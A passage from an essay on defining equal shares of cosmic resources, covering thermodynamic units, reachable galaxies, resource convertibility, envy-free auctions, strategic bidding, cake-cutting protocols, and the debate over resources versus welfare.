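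At 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase a bit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so a joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. In deep space, at about 3 kelvin, a joule can erase up to a hundred times as many. Two people with equal energy could therefore do very different amounts of computing if their computers ran at different temperatures.

Sandberg and colleagues argued that when energy is used matters far more than where. The expansion of the universe cools the background radiation, and in about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will approach a floor of 2.67 × 10^−30 kelvin. At that temperature, a joule can power about 10^30 times as many erasures as it can now. By this reckoning, the mass-energy of Earth alone, used late enough, would support more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. They proposed this as a reason nobody has seen any aliens,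 who may have gathered their resources and gone dormant until the universe gets colder. The proposal is known as the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

If the argument is right, dividing energy equally is almost meaningless. Ana might use her share now, while Ben sleeps for a trillion years and gets 10^30 times as much computation from his.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the argument confuses energy with free energy. The original paper didn't spell out a detailed model, so the critics built one. To reproduce the result, they had to assume that the civilization's fuel store can supply a lot of work but can absorb almost no entropy, so the entropy has to go into the background radiation. Real stores are different. If one part is hotter than another, an engine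 can run between them, power the erasures and push the entropy into the colder part. This can continue until the parts reach the same temperature, by which time the store has paid for

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

erasures. The numerator is the store's negentropy, and the temperature of the background doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, today or in a trillion years.

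Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would eventually pay, but only under two conditions. The civilization must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop wasteful processes in it, and it must already have used up every temperature difference and other imbalance within that matter. Then the only contrast left is between the matter, at a temperature T_R, and the background, at T. The number of erasures still available is

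N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)),

where C is the heat capacity of the matter. For matter at 300 kelvin, the second bracket is about 94 when the background is at 3 kelvin and about 992 when it is at 0.3 kelvin. An owner who spends everything at 3 kelvin and then waits for 0.3 kelvin can get only about 7 more, for a total of 101. So at that stage a patient owner does about ten times as well as an impatient one.

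Even then, the civilization could avoid the wait by building an insulated container, trapping some of the background radiation inside, and using it as another store that can absorb entropy. It could repeat this for as long as it had matter for the walls. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, including matter that is "thermalized and inert", which might give Ben's gravel some value.

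The critics have the stronger argument, at least for the present universe, which is full of hot stars and cold dust. They admit that their model treats the background as an infinite bath that gradually cools, and that a more realistic model could undermine both sides' conclusions. For someone drafting an allocation rule, the main lesson is that negentropy is a better unit than joules. It also covers stores that aren't fuel. Sandberg and colleagues themselves note that particles with aligned spins could be used instead of energy to erase information.

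However, a thing's negentropy depends on which changes it may undergo, because those changes determine S_max. Bennett and colleagues hold some properties of the store fixed, including the kinds of particle it consists of. If atomic nuclei count as fixed kinds, a lump of pure uranium at room temperature is nearly at its maximum entropy and has almost no negentropy. If the nuclei may split, it has an enormous amount. A physicist in 1930 would have calculated the lower figure, so this unit would have undervalued Ben's uranium for the same reason that Zimmermann's test did.

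A given amount of negentropy also doesn't support a fixed amount of computation. A computer can in principle avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards to clear them. It still has to erase data to correct errors and create blank memory. Bennett and colleagues add that computation is subject to something like friction. Each operation generates entropy in inverse proportion to the time it takes, so thinking twice as fast uses twice as much negentropy per step. If Ana wants to keep up with conversations on Earth and Ben is willing to take a century over a sentence, Ben will get far more thoughts from the same amount of negentropy.

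Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization that burned a supercluster's ordinary matter before its protons decayed, in about 10^33 years, would perform 10^80 erasures. If it ran as cold as the paper's hardware limits seem to allow, it would perform 10^93. The theoretical maximum is 10^115, with a pause of 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the background absorbs all the entropy, which their critics reject. But under either account, the total would depend on speed and hardware, which an amount of fuel doesn't specify.

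### Stars, galaxies and distance

Counting stars or galaxies avoids the thermodynamics but makes location much more important. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how far anything that leaves Earth now could ever get. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light leaving now will never reach galaxies more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, which is less than 5 percent of those we can see and 2.5 for each of 8 billion people.

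That figure depends on what counts as a galaxy. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that the observable universe contains about 170 billion galaxies brighter than a standard threshold. If they are spread evenly, between 7 and 8 billion are in the affectable universe, so each person would get slightly less than one. *A Map of the Universe* also estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, or 250 billion per person. A rule based on stars would at least avoid having to define a galaxy.

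The pool is also shrinking. A signal sent a year later reaches about one light-year less far, measured by where the galaxies are today, so the radius of the affectable universe falls by about one light-year a year. This removes three or four of the 20 billion galaxies annually. The loss hardly matters to humanity as a whole, but it falls entirely on whoever owns the galaxies at the edge. If those galaxies were Ben's, he could lose his entire share before his ownership was confirmed.

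Ben will probably lose his galaxies anyway, because only light could reach the edge. Sandberg and colleagues' estimates imply that probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach 36 times as much mass as probes travelling at 50 percent. The total to divide therefore depends on how fast probes can travel.

Many reachable galaxies are too far away for anything to come back. On the measure that discounts expansion, light that leaves now can cover 16.5 billion light-years in all, so a round trip is possible only to galaxies within half that distance. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume and would contain about 2.5 billion galaxies, fewer than one for every three people. Settlers could reach the galaxies allotted to everyone else but could never send a message home.

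Moving matter over such distances also loses most of it. Sandberg and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much of a distant mass could reach home if its owners first travelled there at nearly the speed of light, then used part of it as fuel to push the rest back against the expansion of the universe. At 7 billion light-years, the limit is about 310 kilograms per tonne. Over the whole reachable region, at most 7.7 percent of the mass would arrive.

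Discounting for these losses, so that a tonne at 7 billion light-years counts as 310 kilograms, would be right only for a claimant who stays home. If Ben moves to the galaxy, he has the whole tonne, and Ana's holdings near Earth are the distant ones. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar distinction. Remote galaxies are worth much less than near ones if what people value depends on contact, such as sharing knowledge across a civilization, but distance hardly matters if they value the happiness or beauty of whatever is there.

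Our galaxy is gravitationally bound to only 54 others, and Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will cut this group off from everything else. All his limits assume that the standard cosmological model is correct, and he notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the expansion doesn't keep accelerating, a deed defined by reachability would need to be recalculated.

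### When one number is enough

Under each of these units, some shares count as equal even though their holders could do very different things with them. In *A mathematical theory of resources*, Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014) provide a way to find out whether a better physical unit could exist. They start with convertibility, meaning which bundles of resources can become which others, and then ask whether a number can summarize it.

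Write x ≽ y when the holder of bundle x can turn it into bundle y, and x + y for having both bundles. Three properties follow from the meaning of the symbols:

- Any bundle converts into itself, so x ≽ x.
- Conversions can follow one another, so if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Conversions can happen side by side, so if a ≽ b and c ≽ d, then a + c ≽ b + d.

Coecke and colleagues call a number M(x) assigned to each bundle x a monotone if it never rises in a conversion, meaning that if x ≽ y, then M(x) ≥ M(y). If M(x) is less than M(y), then x can't become y. But x may be unable to become y even when M(x) is larger. For one number to determine which conversions are possible, x ≽ y must hold exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y).

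An example shows how this can fail. Ana has 3 megawatt-hours of charge in batteries and 1 megawatt-hour of hydrogen fuel. Ben has 1 megawatt-hour of charge and 3 of hydrogen. They can discharge a battery or vent some gas, but they have no equipment for converting charge into hydrogen or hydrogen into charge. Ana can't produce Ben's bundle because she has too little hydrogen, and Ben can't produce Ana's because he has too little charge.

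Suppose some number M represented this ordering. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so either M(Ana) ≥ M(Ben) or M(Ben) ≥ M(Ana). The first would mean that Ana could produce Ben's bundle, and the second that Ben could produce Ana's. Both are false, so no such number exists in any unit. Total energy is 4 megawatt-hours for each of them, so a rule based on it would treat the shares as equal, but that wouldn't help Ana if she needs hydrogen.

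Now give both of them an electrolyser, which makes hydrogen from electricity, and a fuel cell, which does the opposite. Suppose each machine wastes half of what goes in. If Ana puts 2 megawatt-hours of charge through the electrolyser, she ends up with 1 of charge and 2 of hydrogen, so she still can't match Ben's bundle. But the machines do limit the exchange rates that make sense. Two units of charge can become one of hydrogen, so hydrogen can't be worth more than twice as much as charge. By the same reasoning, it can't be worth less than half as much. Any rate in between is consistent with what the machines can do, and the choice decides who is richer:

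| Value of hydrogen relative to charge | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fritz (2015), in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, shows how to find the best possible conversion rate in cases like this. The rate is the lowest ratio of the starting bundle's value to the target's across all permitted sets of values. For converting Ana's bundle into Ben's, the best rate is 5/7. Seven copies of her bundle contain 21 units of charge and 7 of hydrogen. Putting 16 units of the charge through the electrolyser leaves her with 5 of charge and 15 of hydrogen, which is five copies of Ben's bundle.

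The rate in the other direction is also 5/7. A round trip from Ana's bundle to Ben's and back therefore returns 25/49 of the original, or about 51 percent. Fritz proves that one number captures large-scale convertibility exactly when nothing is lost on such round trips, that is, when

R(x → y) × R(y → x) = 1

whenever both rates are finite. With better machines the range of permitted exchange rates narrows. At 90 percent efficiency, hydrogen would have to be worth between 0.9 and 1.11 times as much as charge. With perfect machines only a value of 1 remains, and total energy becomes the right measure for these two goods.

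The theorem assumes that owners can throw anything away without using other resources, and that some standard good can buy any other. It also assumes that they can work in bulk, borrow and return equipment, and use up a negligible amount of another resource to start a process. Fritz points out that the prices for buying and selling a thing may differ for a small trader but coincide for someone who operates on a large scale with every tool available. A superintelligent system might have all these advantages, while Ana, with a single share and no electrolyser, has none. An exchange rate that is accurate for the system could therefore be badly wrong for her. Free disposal is also doubtful in practice. Coecke and colleagues mention nuclear waste, which takes other resources to manage, so a larger share of it would leave Ben worse off.

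Fritz also asks when a number works without these concessions. Every pair of bundles must be comparable. If x is strictly better than y, it must also stay strictly better when the same thing is added to both. Designs fail this test because one copy is better than none, but a second copy adds nothing. Finally, no resource can outweigh every quantity of another. Suppose the owner of a self-replicating machine can convert it into any amount of ore, but no amount of ore can be converted into such a machine. All the bundles are comparable, since the one with more machines is better, and if the machines are equal in number, the one with more ore is better. But no measure that adds up across bundles can represent this ordering. If a tonne of ore has any positive value, enough ore would be worth more than the machine, and if it has no value, two tonnes would be worth the same as one.

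Fritz calls the existence of a single number "an extremely strong condition" and expects it to fail in many cases of interest.

### Why entropy works and where it stops working

A single number does succeed in one famous case, that of entropy. In *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason (1999) derived entropy from a convertibility relation, without assuming anything about heat or temperature. They call one state of a system accessible from another if some device can bring about the change and return to its own initial condition, so that the only other effect is that a weight has moved up or down. The process may be violent, such as breaking the system with a hammer and reassembling it.

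Lieb and Yngvason's argument depends on the comparison hypothesis, which says that any two states of the same system are comparable, meaning that at least one is accessible from the other. Given this and six basic axioms, there is a function S such that, for comparable states X and Y, Y is accessible from X exactly when S(X) ≤ S(Y). Bundles like Ana's and Ben's, where neither can become the other, would violate the hypothesis. Lieb and Yngvason derive it from further axioms about pressure and about how bodies reach a common temperature when they touch. Uffink, in *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics*, called their result "true progress in the formulation of the second law".

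But entropy wouldn't give Ana and Ben equal shares, because the relation that defines it doesn't count how much work the weight supplies. A falling weight can slowly compress the gas in an insulated cylinder, and the gas can expand again and lift the weight back. In the ideal case, the compressed and expanded states have the same entropy, although the compressed gas contains more energy. If Ana received the compressed gas and Ben the expanded gas, a rule that measured only entropy would count their shares as equal, but Ana could get more work out of hers.

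Some substances also can't be compared this way. Lieb and Yngvason point out that nobody can turn lead into gold by such a process, and that a mole of hydrogen (a standard number of molecules) isn't comparable with a mole of oxygen. Hydrogen and oxygen together are comparable with water because they can become water, but uranium ore isn't comparable with gravel. A system that could rearrange atomic nuclei could compare more things, so the measure again depends on technology.

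The theory is also difficult to apply to stars, because it relies on scaling. Two glasses of water can combine into one large glass with the same properties, but as Lieb and Yngvason put it, "Two suns cannot unite to form one bigger sun with the same properties", because gravity changes the result. They think one could still define a star's entropy by its effect on a standard body, but this would require stronger axioms, including comparability for all systems. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) notes that where the parts of a system are correlated, or its entropy doesn't grow in proportion to its size, the usual statistical measure of entropy may satisfy the theory only approximately. Galaxies are held together by gravity, so entropy, the best example of a single measure, is least well founded for the largest items in a cosmic allocation.

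Drafters could use several numbers instead of one. Coecke and colleagues prove that some set of monotones always captures convertibility completely, but their proof uses one monotone for every possible bundle, and the set is useful only if it is short. For batteries and hydrogen without any machines, two numbers are enough. A rule could require equality in both numbers, or it could fix an exchange rate by convention, as climate agreements do when they count methane in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Equality in both would give Ana and Ben 2 megawatt-hours of charge and 2 of hydrogen each. That division is equal in every physical unit, but if Ana can use only hydrogen and Ben only charge, both would be better off with a different one.

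## Can the claimants' own valuations define an equal share?

When no physical unit can rank battery charge against hydrogen, somebody has to choose an exchange rate between them. The drafters could set one for everybody or base it on the claimants' own preferences.

The philosopher John Rawls took the first approach in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He compared people's holdings of "primary goods" because he didn't want to compare how satisfied they are. These are things people need whatever they plan to do with their lives, including liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow imagined one person who is happy with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without rare claret and plovers' eggs. If their incomes are the same, Rawls has to treat them as equally well off.

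Arrow objected that a list with more than one good needs weights. He thought choosing them was in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction, which Rawls had hoped to avoid. Income alone doesn't work either. Arrow described a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people, and asked whether an equal income makes that person equal. Rawls could add health to the list, but then somebody must decide how much money a given amount of health is worth.

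*Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* replaces the index with a partial ordering, which ranks some people's prospects above others' and leaves some pairs unranked. That may be enough for Rawls, who mainly wanted to improve the position of the worst off, but it doesn't define an equal division between Ana and Ben if their prospects are unranked.

Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, sets three conditions for any method of valuing shares of Earth's natural resources. The method must not depend on an arbitrary earlier or expected distribution. It must give no claimant a legitimate reason to feel alienated by it. And it must not leave some people with fewer resources because of their race, religion, culture or a similar trait. Brown argues that an auction can meet all three.

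### An auction with equal budgets

The auction is Dworkin's. The survivors bid with equal numbers of clamshells, and their talents are not among the lots. The auctioneer offers the island in lots and adjusts the prices until everything sells. If anyone then changes their bids or asks for different lots, the auctioneer starts again. This continues until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle, a condition Dworkin called the envy test. The idea of an envy-free division came from the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian, according to the *Editors' Note* to Varian's assessment of Dworkin.

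If Dworkin is right, nobody can say what an equal share is without a market. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, contrasts this with the usual view that markets are to blame for inequality.

Economists call the general version competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Each claimant gets the same budget of an artificial currency. Prices are set so that when each claimant buys the bundle they like best within that budget, every order is filled and everything sells.

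Suppose Ana and Ben each spread 100 points over the near sunlight and the ten galaxies. Ana gives the sunlight 80 and the galaxies 20, while Ben gives them 60 and 40. Suppose also that half of a good is worth half its points. Each has a budget of 1, so the two prices must add up to 2.

At prices of 1 and 1, both would spend everything on sunlight and order twice as much as there is, so its price has to rise. Ben is the first to consider switching to galaxies, when the price ratio reaches 60 to 40, or 1.2 for all the sunlight and 0.8 for all the galaxies. One unit of currency then buys Ben 50 points' worth of either good, while it buys Ana 66.7 points' worth of sunlight but only 25 of galaxies. Ana therefore spends her whole budget on sunlight and gets 1/1.2, or five sixths, of it. Ben buys all the galaxies for 0.8 and spends his remaining 0.2 on the last sixth of the sunlight.

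Ana values her own share at 66.7 and Ben's at 33.3. Ben values his own share at 40 + 10 = 50 and Ana's at 50, so neither envies the other. If they had halved everything, each would have valued their half at 50, so the auction makes Ana better off and leaves Ben equally well off.

Neither Ana nor Ben envies the other because they face the same prices with the same budget of 1, so either could have bought the other's bundle. No other division could help one of them without hurting the other, either. If another division gave Ana a bundle she liked better than her own, that bundle would have to cost more than 1, or she would have bought it. If it also gave Ben a bundle he liked at least as well as his own, that bundle would have to cost at least 1. The two bundles together would then cost more than 2, but all the available goods cost exactly 2.

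The method also avoids comparing Ana's satisfaction with Ben's, because only the ratio between a person's own numbers affects what that person buys. Ana's 66.7 and Ben's 50 therefore measure only what share of the total value each has received, by that person's own valuation, and don't show that Ana is happier.

Brown's first condition is still a difficulty. Prices depend on what people want, and what people want depends partly on what they expect to get, since somebody who expects a small share is unlikely to plan a life that requires a galaxy. Dworkin had already seen this "danger of a fatal circle" in equal welfare. Brown replies that bidders can revise their plans along with their bids, and that the outcome isn't arbitrary if they base both on honest estimates of what a fair share will be.

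On alienation, Brown imagines Luddites who reject computers while everyone else bids up the price of silicon. He thinks they have no legitimate complaint, because the same auction also puts a high price on the special stone, wood and reed they use in their crafts. A simpler answer is that the Luddites gain from a high silicon price, because the more clamshells other people spend on silicon, the fewer they have left to bid for reeds.

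The hardest case for Brown comes from the philosopher Avery Kolers, who sets the auction in 1930. The Bedouin want the Arabian desert to travel across, and oil entrepreneurs want what lies underneath it. The Bedouin must outbid them or leave. Kolers concludes that they need "the capacity to deny that the oil under their feet is a resource". Brown finds this patronizing, since the Bedouin may well want oil for their lamps. He would have the auctioneer sell some desert with full rights and some with a ban on drilling. Oil companies would have little interest in the restricted lots, so the Bedouin could afford them. In the same way, Ana could buy a forest that nobody may fell. But the claimants' bids can't determine how many lots carry restrictions, because someone has to decide that before the bidding starts, and every lot sold with a drilling ban takes oil away from people who wanted it.

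### What a false report gains

This assumes that Ben tells the truth. Suppose he reports 79 for the sunlight and 21 for the galaxies. The system then has to price the sunlight at 1.58 and the galaxies at 0.42 for him to be willing to buy any galaxies under his reported values. Ana still prefers sunlight at those prices, but her budget buys only 63 percent of it. Ben gets the galaxies for 0.42 and has 0.58 left for the other 37 percent of the sunlight.

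| Division | Ana's share | Worth to Ana | Ben's share | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything | 50% of sunlight, half the galaxies | 50 | 50% of sunlight, half the galaxies | 50 |
| Auction, honest reports | 83% of sunlight | 66.7 | 17% of sunlight, all the galaxies | 50 |
| Auction, Ben reports 79 and 21 | 63% of sunlight | 50.6 | 37% of sunlight, all the galaxies | 62.0 |

Ana loses nearly all of her gain because of the lie, and most of it goes to Ben. She values Ben's share at 49.4, slightly less than her own, so an inspector who knew everyone's true preferences but checked only for envy would approve the division.

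Lying is risky for Ben. If he exaggerates too much and reports 81, the system concludes that he values sunlight more than Ana does. He then gets five eighths of the sunlight and no galaxies, which is worth only 37.5 to him. To gain by lying, he has to know roughly what Ana wants. That used to be hard to find out, but a claimant with a superintelligent adviser might know it very well.

A larger population makes it harder for one person to gain by misreporting. With a million Anas and a million Bens, one Ben who reported 79 would gain nothing, because the honest Bens would keep the price of sunlight at 1.2. But if all the Bens took advice from the same system, they could shift the price together. Anyone designing an allocation rule for a world of AI advisers would have to worry about this much more than Dworkin did with his castaways.

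Dworkin's auction is known to be open to strategic bidding. A class at Pomona College found this, and Arrow discussed a closely related problem in 1973. If a government taxed people on what they could earn rather than what they do earn, nobody could escape the tax by working less. But the government would have to ask people how much they could earn, and Arrow wrote that practical economists would expect nobody to answer truthfully when a truthful answer would cost them so much. Brown acknowledges that his defence of the auction also relies on good faith. It belongs to what philosophers call ideal theory, which assumes that people are committed to the principle and try to make it work.

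Lying can't change the result of halving everything, because the rule doesn't use claimants' reported valuations. In this example, however, Ana gets a quarter less than she would under honest bidding. Drafters might accept that loss if they expected most claimants to lie skillfully.

### Cutting and choosing

Peterson and colleagues saw promise in "I cut, you choose", which needs no prices or reports. One person divides everything into two parts and the other takes the part they prefer.

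If Ana cuts, she might put five eighths of the sunlight on one side and the rest of the sunlight with the galaxies on the other, so that each side is worth 50 to her. Ben takes the side with the galaxies, which is worth 62.5 to him. If Ben cuts, he might set five sixths of the sunlight against everything else, and Ana would take the sunlight and get 66.7. Neither envies the other in either case, but only the chooser gets more than 50. A cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can reverse this. Ana could offer Ben the galaxies with very slightly more than a sixth of the sunlight. He would take that side because it is worth just over 50 to him, and she would keep almost 66.7.

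John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a procedure for three people in the 1960s. The third person here is Clara, and "the cake" is the mathematicians' term for whatever they are dividing.

1. Ana cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. Ben trims his favourite piece until it ties with his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
3. Clara picks a piece, then Ben, who must take the trimmed piece if Clara left it. Ana gets the last piece, which is always an untrimmed one.
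4. Either Ben or Clara now has the trimmed piece. The other one divides the trimmings into three parts of equal value to them. The holder of the trimmed piece picks first, then Ana, then the person who divided the trimmings.

Ana picks second from the trimmings, but she can't envy the person who picks first. Even with all the trimmings, that person would only have put one of Ana's original thirds back together, and she already has a third.

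Researchers say that Ana dominates this person, which means that she values her own share at least as much as this person's share and all the remaining cake combined. Procedures for larger groups hand out cake without creating envy until some of the members each dominate all the others. Those members can then leave with their shares, and the others divide the remaining cake in the same way.

Reaching that point turned out to be very hard. Mathematicians measure the difficulty by counting two kinds of questions: what a stretch of cake is worth to someone, and where that person would cut to get a piece of a given value. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published a procedure for any number of people in 1995, but the number of questions depended on people's tastes and had no upper limit. Aziz and Mackenzie (2016), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number*, gave the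 first procedure with a limit that depends only on n, the number of people. The limit is a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below. For four people, the top two levels make 4^4 = 256, and the top three make 4^256, or about 10^154. With three levels still to apply, this already far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

For years the only general improvement was an unpublished one from 2023. Then several appeared within about three months. Ye and Bai (2026), in *Cutting Down the Tower*, lowered the limit on the number of questions to 2^n times a polynomial in n. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, used random choices to reach an average of about n^30 questions. In November, *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) presented a method that uses no randomness and needs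 at most on the order of n^7 log n questions. It reaches the same bound for dividing chores, which would cover burdens such as nuclear waste.

Even n^7 log n questions would be far too many for humanity, since with 8 billion people that is more than 10^70. Ariel Procaccia proved in 2009 that any envy-free procedure needs at least on the order of n^2 questions. If the constant factor is about 1, each person would have to answer 8 billion questions, which would take about 250 years at one per second. A system that could predict people's answers wouldn't have to ask them, but the division would then rest on predictions that the claimants would have trouble checking.

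Claimants might also have trouble checking the procedure. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, recounts that Aziz and Mackenzie revised their protocol after two researchers found a five-person counterexample to an early version. Psomas knows of no error in the revised protocol but admits he doesn't understand it. So he had language models generate proofs for a simpler one, rejected faster protocols as too complicated, and checked every line of the result himself. His version fits in a few pages but needs up to 2^O(n log n) questions for n claimants, many more than the fastest protocol. Since others have to be able to check the result of an allocation rule, the simplicity may be worth the extra questions.

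These procedures can also give people shares made of many small, scattered pieces. If Ana wants one connected region, she has to tolerate a little envy, up to a fraction ε of the whole cake's value. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (2026) presents an efficient method for five people. For seven or more, *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) proves that every deterministic method sometimes needs a number of questions at least proportional to ε^(−1/3), so this minimum grows tenfold when the allowed envy is made a thousand times smaller.

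Prices are more practical at this scale because Ana doesn't need to inspect 8 billion other shares. She only needs to confirm that everyone had the same budget and that she couldn't have bought anything better with hers. But someone first has to sort the universe into a manageable number of goods with prices, whereas a cake-cutting procedure can handle a resource that differs at every point.

### Things that nobody can split

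Equal budgets fail when Ana and Ben both want a single thing, such as the best lunar peak for collecting sunlight. If each has a budget of 1, no price clears the market, because both can afford the peak at any price up to 1 and neither can afford it above that.

In "The Combinatorial Assignment Problem" (2011), which deals with university courses, the economist Eric Budish proposed fixing this by making the budgets slightly unequal. If Ana has 1.01 and Ben has 1, a price of 1.005 gives Ana the peak, and a lottery can decide who gets the larger budget. Some envy remains, but with nearly equal budgets, any student who envied a classmate's timetable would stop if the classmate dropped a single course. That standard is reasonable for courses but weak for galaxies, because the single item that Ben would have to ignore might be most of what Ana owns.

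Budish's budgets clear the market only approximately. He measures the error by squaring the gap between demand and supply for each type of good, adding the squares and taking the square root. He proves that some set of prices keeps this error at or below √(σM)/2, where M is the number of types and σ is the smaller of M and twice the most items one person may hold. This limit doesn't grow with the number of students or seats, so a university with hundreds of seats in each course can tolerate the error.

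For ten different galaxies and at most five per person, the limit on the error is 5. Suppose the system promised the same five galaxies to both Ana and Ben, and the other five to no one. Five galaxies would have one claimant too many and five would have none, so the error would be √10, or about 3.2. The guarantee therefore allows a division that misallocates every galaxy. The method suits goods that come in many copies, so it is a poor fit for galaxies, which are all different.

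### Bidding without knowing what a galaxy is worth

An auction also needs bidders who know what they want. In 2026 Thomas Kwa estimated that if distant galaxies came up for sale, an average one would cost the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. He called this a weakly held guess. The upper figure is the value of all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, divided by the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The lower figure is a hundredth of that, because Kwa thought that if galaxies sold for less, whoever held power a thousand years later would declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

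One reply to Kwa was that people might not be able to keep their present fraction of the world's wealth over such periods. Another was that capital would probably lose most of its bargaining power once a nanofactory and the right designs were enough to build almost anything.

So even people who enjoy thinking about this can't estimate the price to within a factor of a hundred, and much of their uncertainty is unrelated to what a galaxy contains. Kwa's price also wouldn't settle what an equal share is, because it would come from bids by people with today's very unequal fortunes, and equal budgets could produce quite a different price.

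Vague preferences matter because small changes in them shift a lot of property. If Ben had valued the sunlight at 50 instead of 60, both prices would have been 1, and Ana would have bought all the sunlight instead of five sixths of it. Ben has never owned a galaxy, so he might say 50 one day and 60 the next. Two of the Pomona students raised the same worry about Dworkin's island, since few people know all their ambitions at one time.

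Ben could ask an AI adviser what his valuations should be. If most claimants did that, the advisers' opinions would largely set the prices. The result would still pass the envy test, but it would be unclear whose valuations had defined the equal share.

### Equal bundles and unequal bodies

Suppose Ben knows exactly what he wants and reports it truthfully, but has haemophilia, as in Arrow's example. He must spend part of his budget on treatment that only brings him to the health Ana has without it. The envy test doesn't detect this disadvantage. Ben would like to have Ana's health, but he wouldn't swap bundles with her, because hers contains no treatment.

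In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) made this a general objection to measuring people's advantages by the goods they hold. He argued that an index of primary goods might work well if people were much alike, but they differ in health, climate, location, working conditions, temperament "and even body size". These differences are too widespread to treat as a few hard cases. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities instead, roughly what they are actually able to do and be (*Amartya Sen*, 2010, a blog post on the debate).

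Dworkin's answer was the hypothetical insurance he also proposed for people with less marketable talents. Everyone would face the same risk of a condition and could buy cover out of an equal budget. If one person in 10,000 had the haemophilia in Arrow's example, and treatment cost $4,000 a year, full cover would cost each person 40 cents a year. Nearly everybody would buy it, so the rule should be to collect the premiums and pay for the treatment. The answer is less satisfying where no payment can repair the loss, or where treatment costs so much that most people would insure for only part of it.

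Sen's objection to equal bundles seems right, but a cosmic division would change the cases in which it matters. Hardly any medical need would use a noticeable part of an equal share of the Sun's output, but other differences would still matter. If one digital mind's hardware uses a thousand times as much energy per thought as another's, an equal supply of energy gives it a thousandth as many thoughts. Compensating for this would encourage claimants to move to wasteful hardware just before the division, but without compensation, minds that never had a choice would be penalized. Insurance could in principle treat these cases differently, because it covers bad luck and not decisions, but the system would have to find out which minds had chosen their hardware.

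Capabilities would need weights too, just as Ana's ship and Ben's telescope did when the measure was power.

### Does equality of resources collapse into equality of welfare?

If the rule compensates Ben for his illness, it is hard to say what else it should compensate for. Roemer (1986), in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, examined how far such compensation must go. He stated axioms that he thought any rule for equalizing resources must satisfy, and proved that the only rule satisfying them across a large enough range of economies is the one that gives everyone the same utility.

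The intuition comes from a story about Andrea and Bob. Bob enjoys corn less than Andrea does because his body has less endorphin, a chemical that affects pleasure. Suppose Andrea gets 2 units of enjoyment from each bushel and Bob gets 1. If they split 12 bushels equally, Andrea gets 12 units and Bob gets 6. But if endorphins are a resource, Bob has less of one resource, and an equal division should compensate him with more corn. With 4 bushels for Andrea and 8 for Bob, each gets 8 units. Compensating in this way for every physical cause of a difference in enjoyment turns equality of resources into equality of welfare.

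Roemer turned the intuition into an axiom called CONRAD, short for "consistency of resource allocation across dimensions". It applies to cases such as a world that has only corn and another that has corn and endorphins. If, once the rule has distributed the endorphins in the second world, corn affects everyone's utility there exactly as it does in the first, the rule must divide the corn identically in both. Other axioms require the division to be efficient and forbid anyone's utility from falling when there is more to divide. The rule may also take into account only the amounts of goods and people's utility functions, not which goods they are.

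Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, replied that these axioms already assume that welfare is what matters. Because the rule doesn't distinguish between goods, CONRAD applies whenever the utilities match, even if the extra good is something like cheese, which some people like with their crackers, and not a hidden cause of anyone's preferences. The two worlds might not even contain the same goods. The natural reason to require the same division in all these cases is that only utility counts, which someone who wants to equalize resources instead of welfare denies.

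This is a good reply to the theorem, though Scanlon grants that Bob's story has some intuitive force. A superintelligent system that understood brains thoroughly could probably find a physical cause for almost every difference in enjoyment. If the drafters defined a resource as anything that affects how satisfied a claimant is, the system could end up equalizing welfare without using any of Roemer's axioms. It would then have to compare Ana's satisfaction with Ben's, which the auction had made unnecessary. Defining the pool to exclude bodies avoids this, but leaves Bob uncompensated unless a separate scheme, such as insurance, covers him.

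Scanlon would name the resources that count and justify each one by an interest that people with different tastes share, such as an interest in food, shelter, education or the opportunity to practise a religion. The rule would protect everyone's freedom to worship, but it would not compensate a person whose chosen faith made them feel guilty. A rule that equalized welfare would have to count the guilt as a loss and compensate for it, which Scanlon finds distinctly odd, since believers keep their faith because they think it is right.

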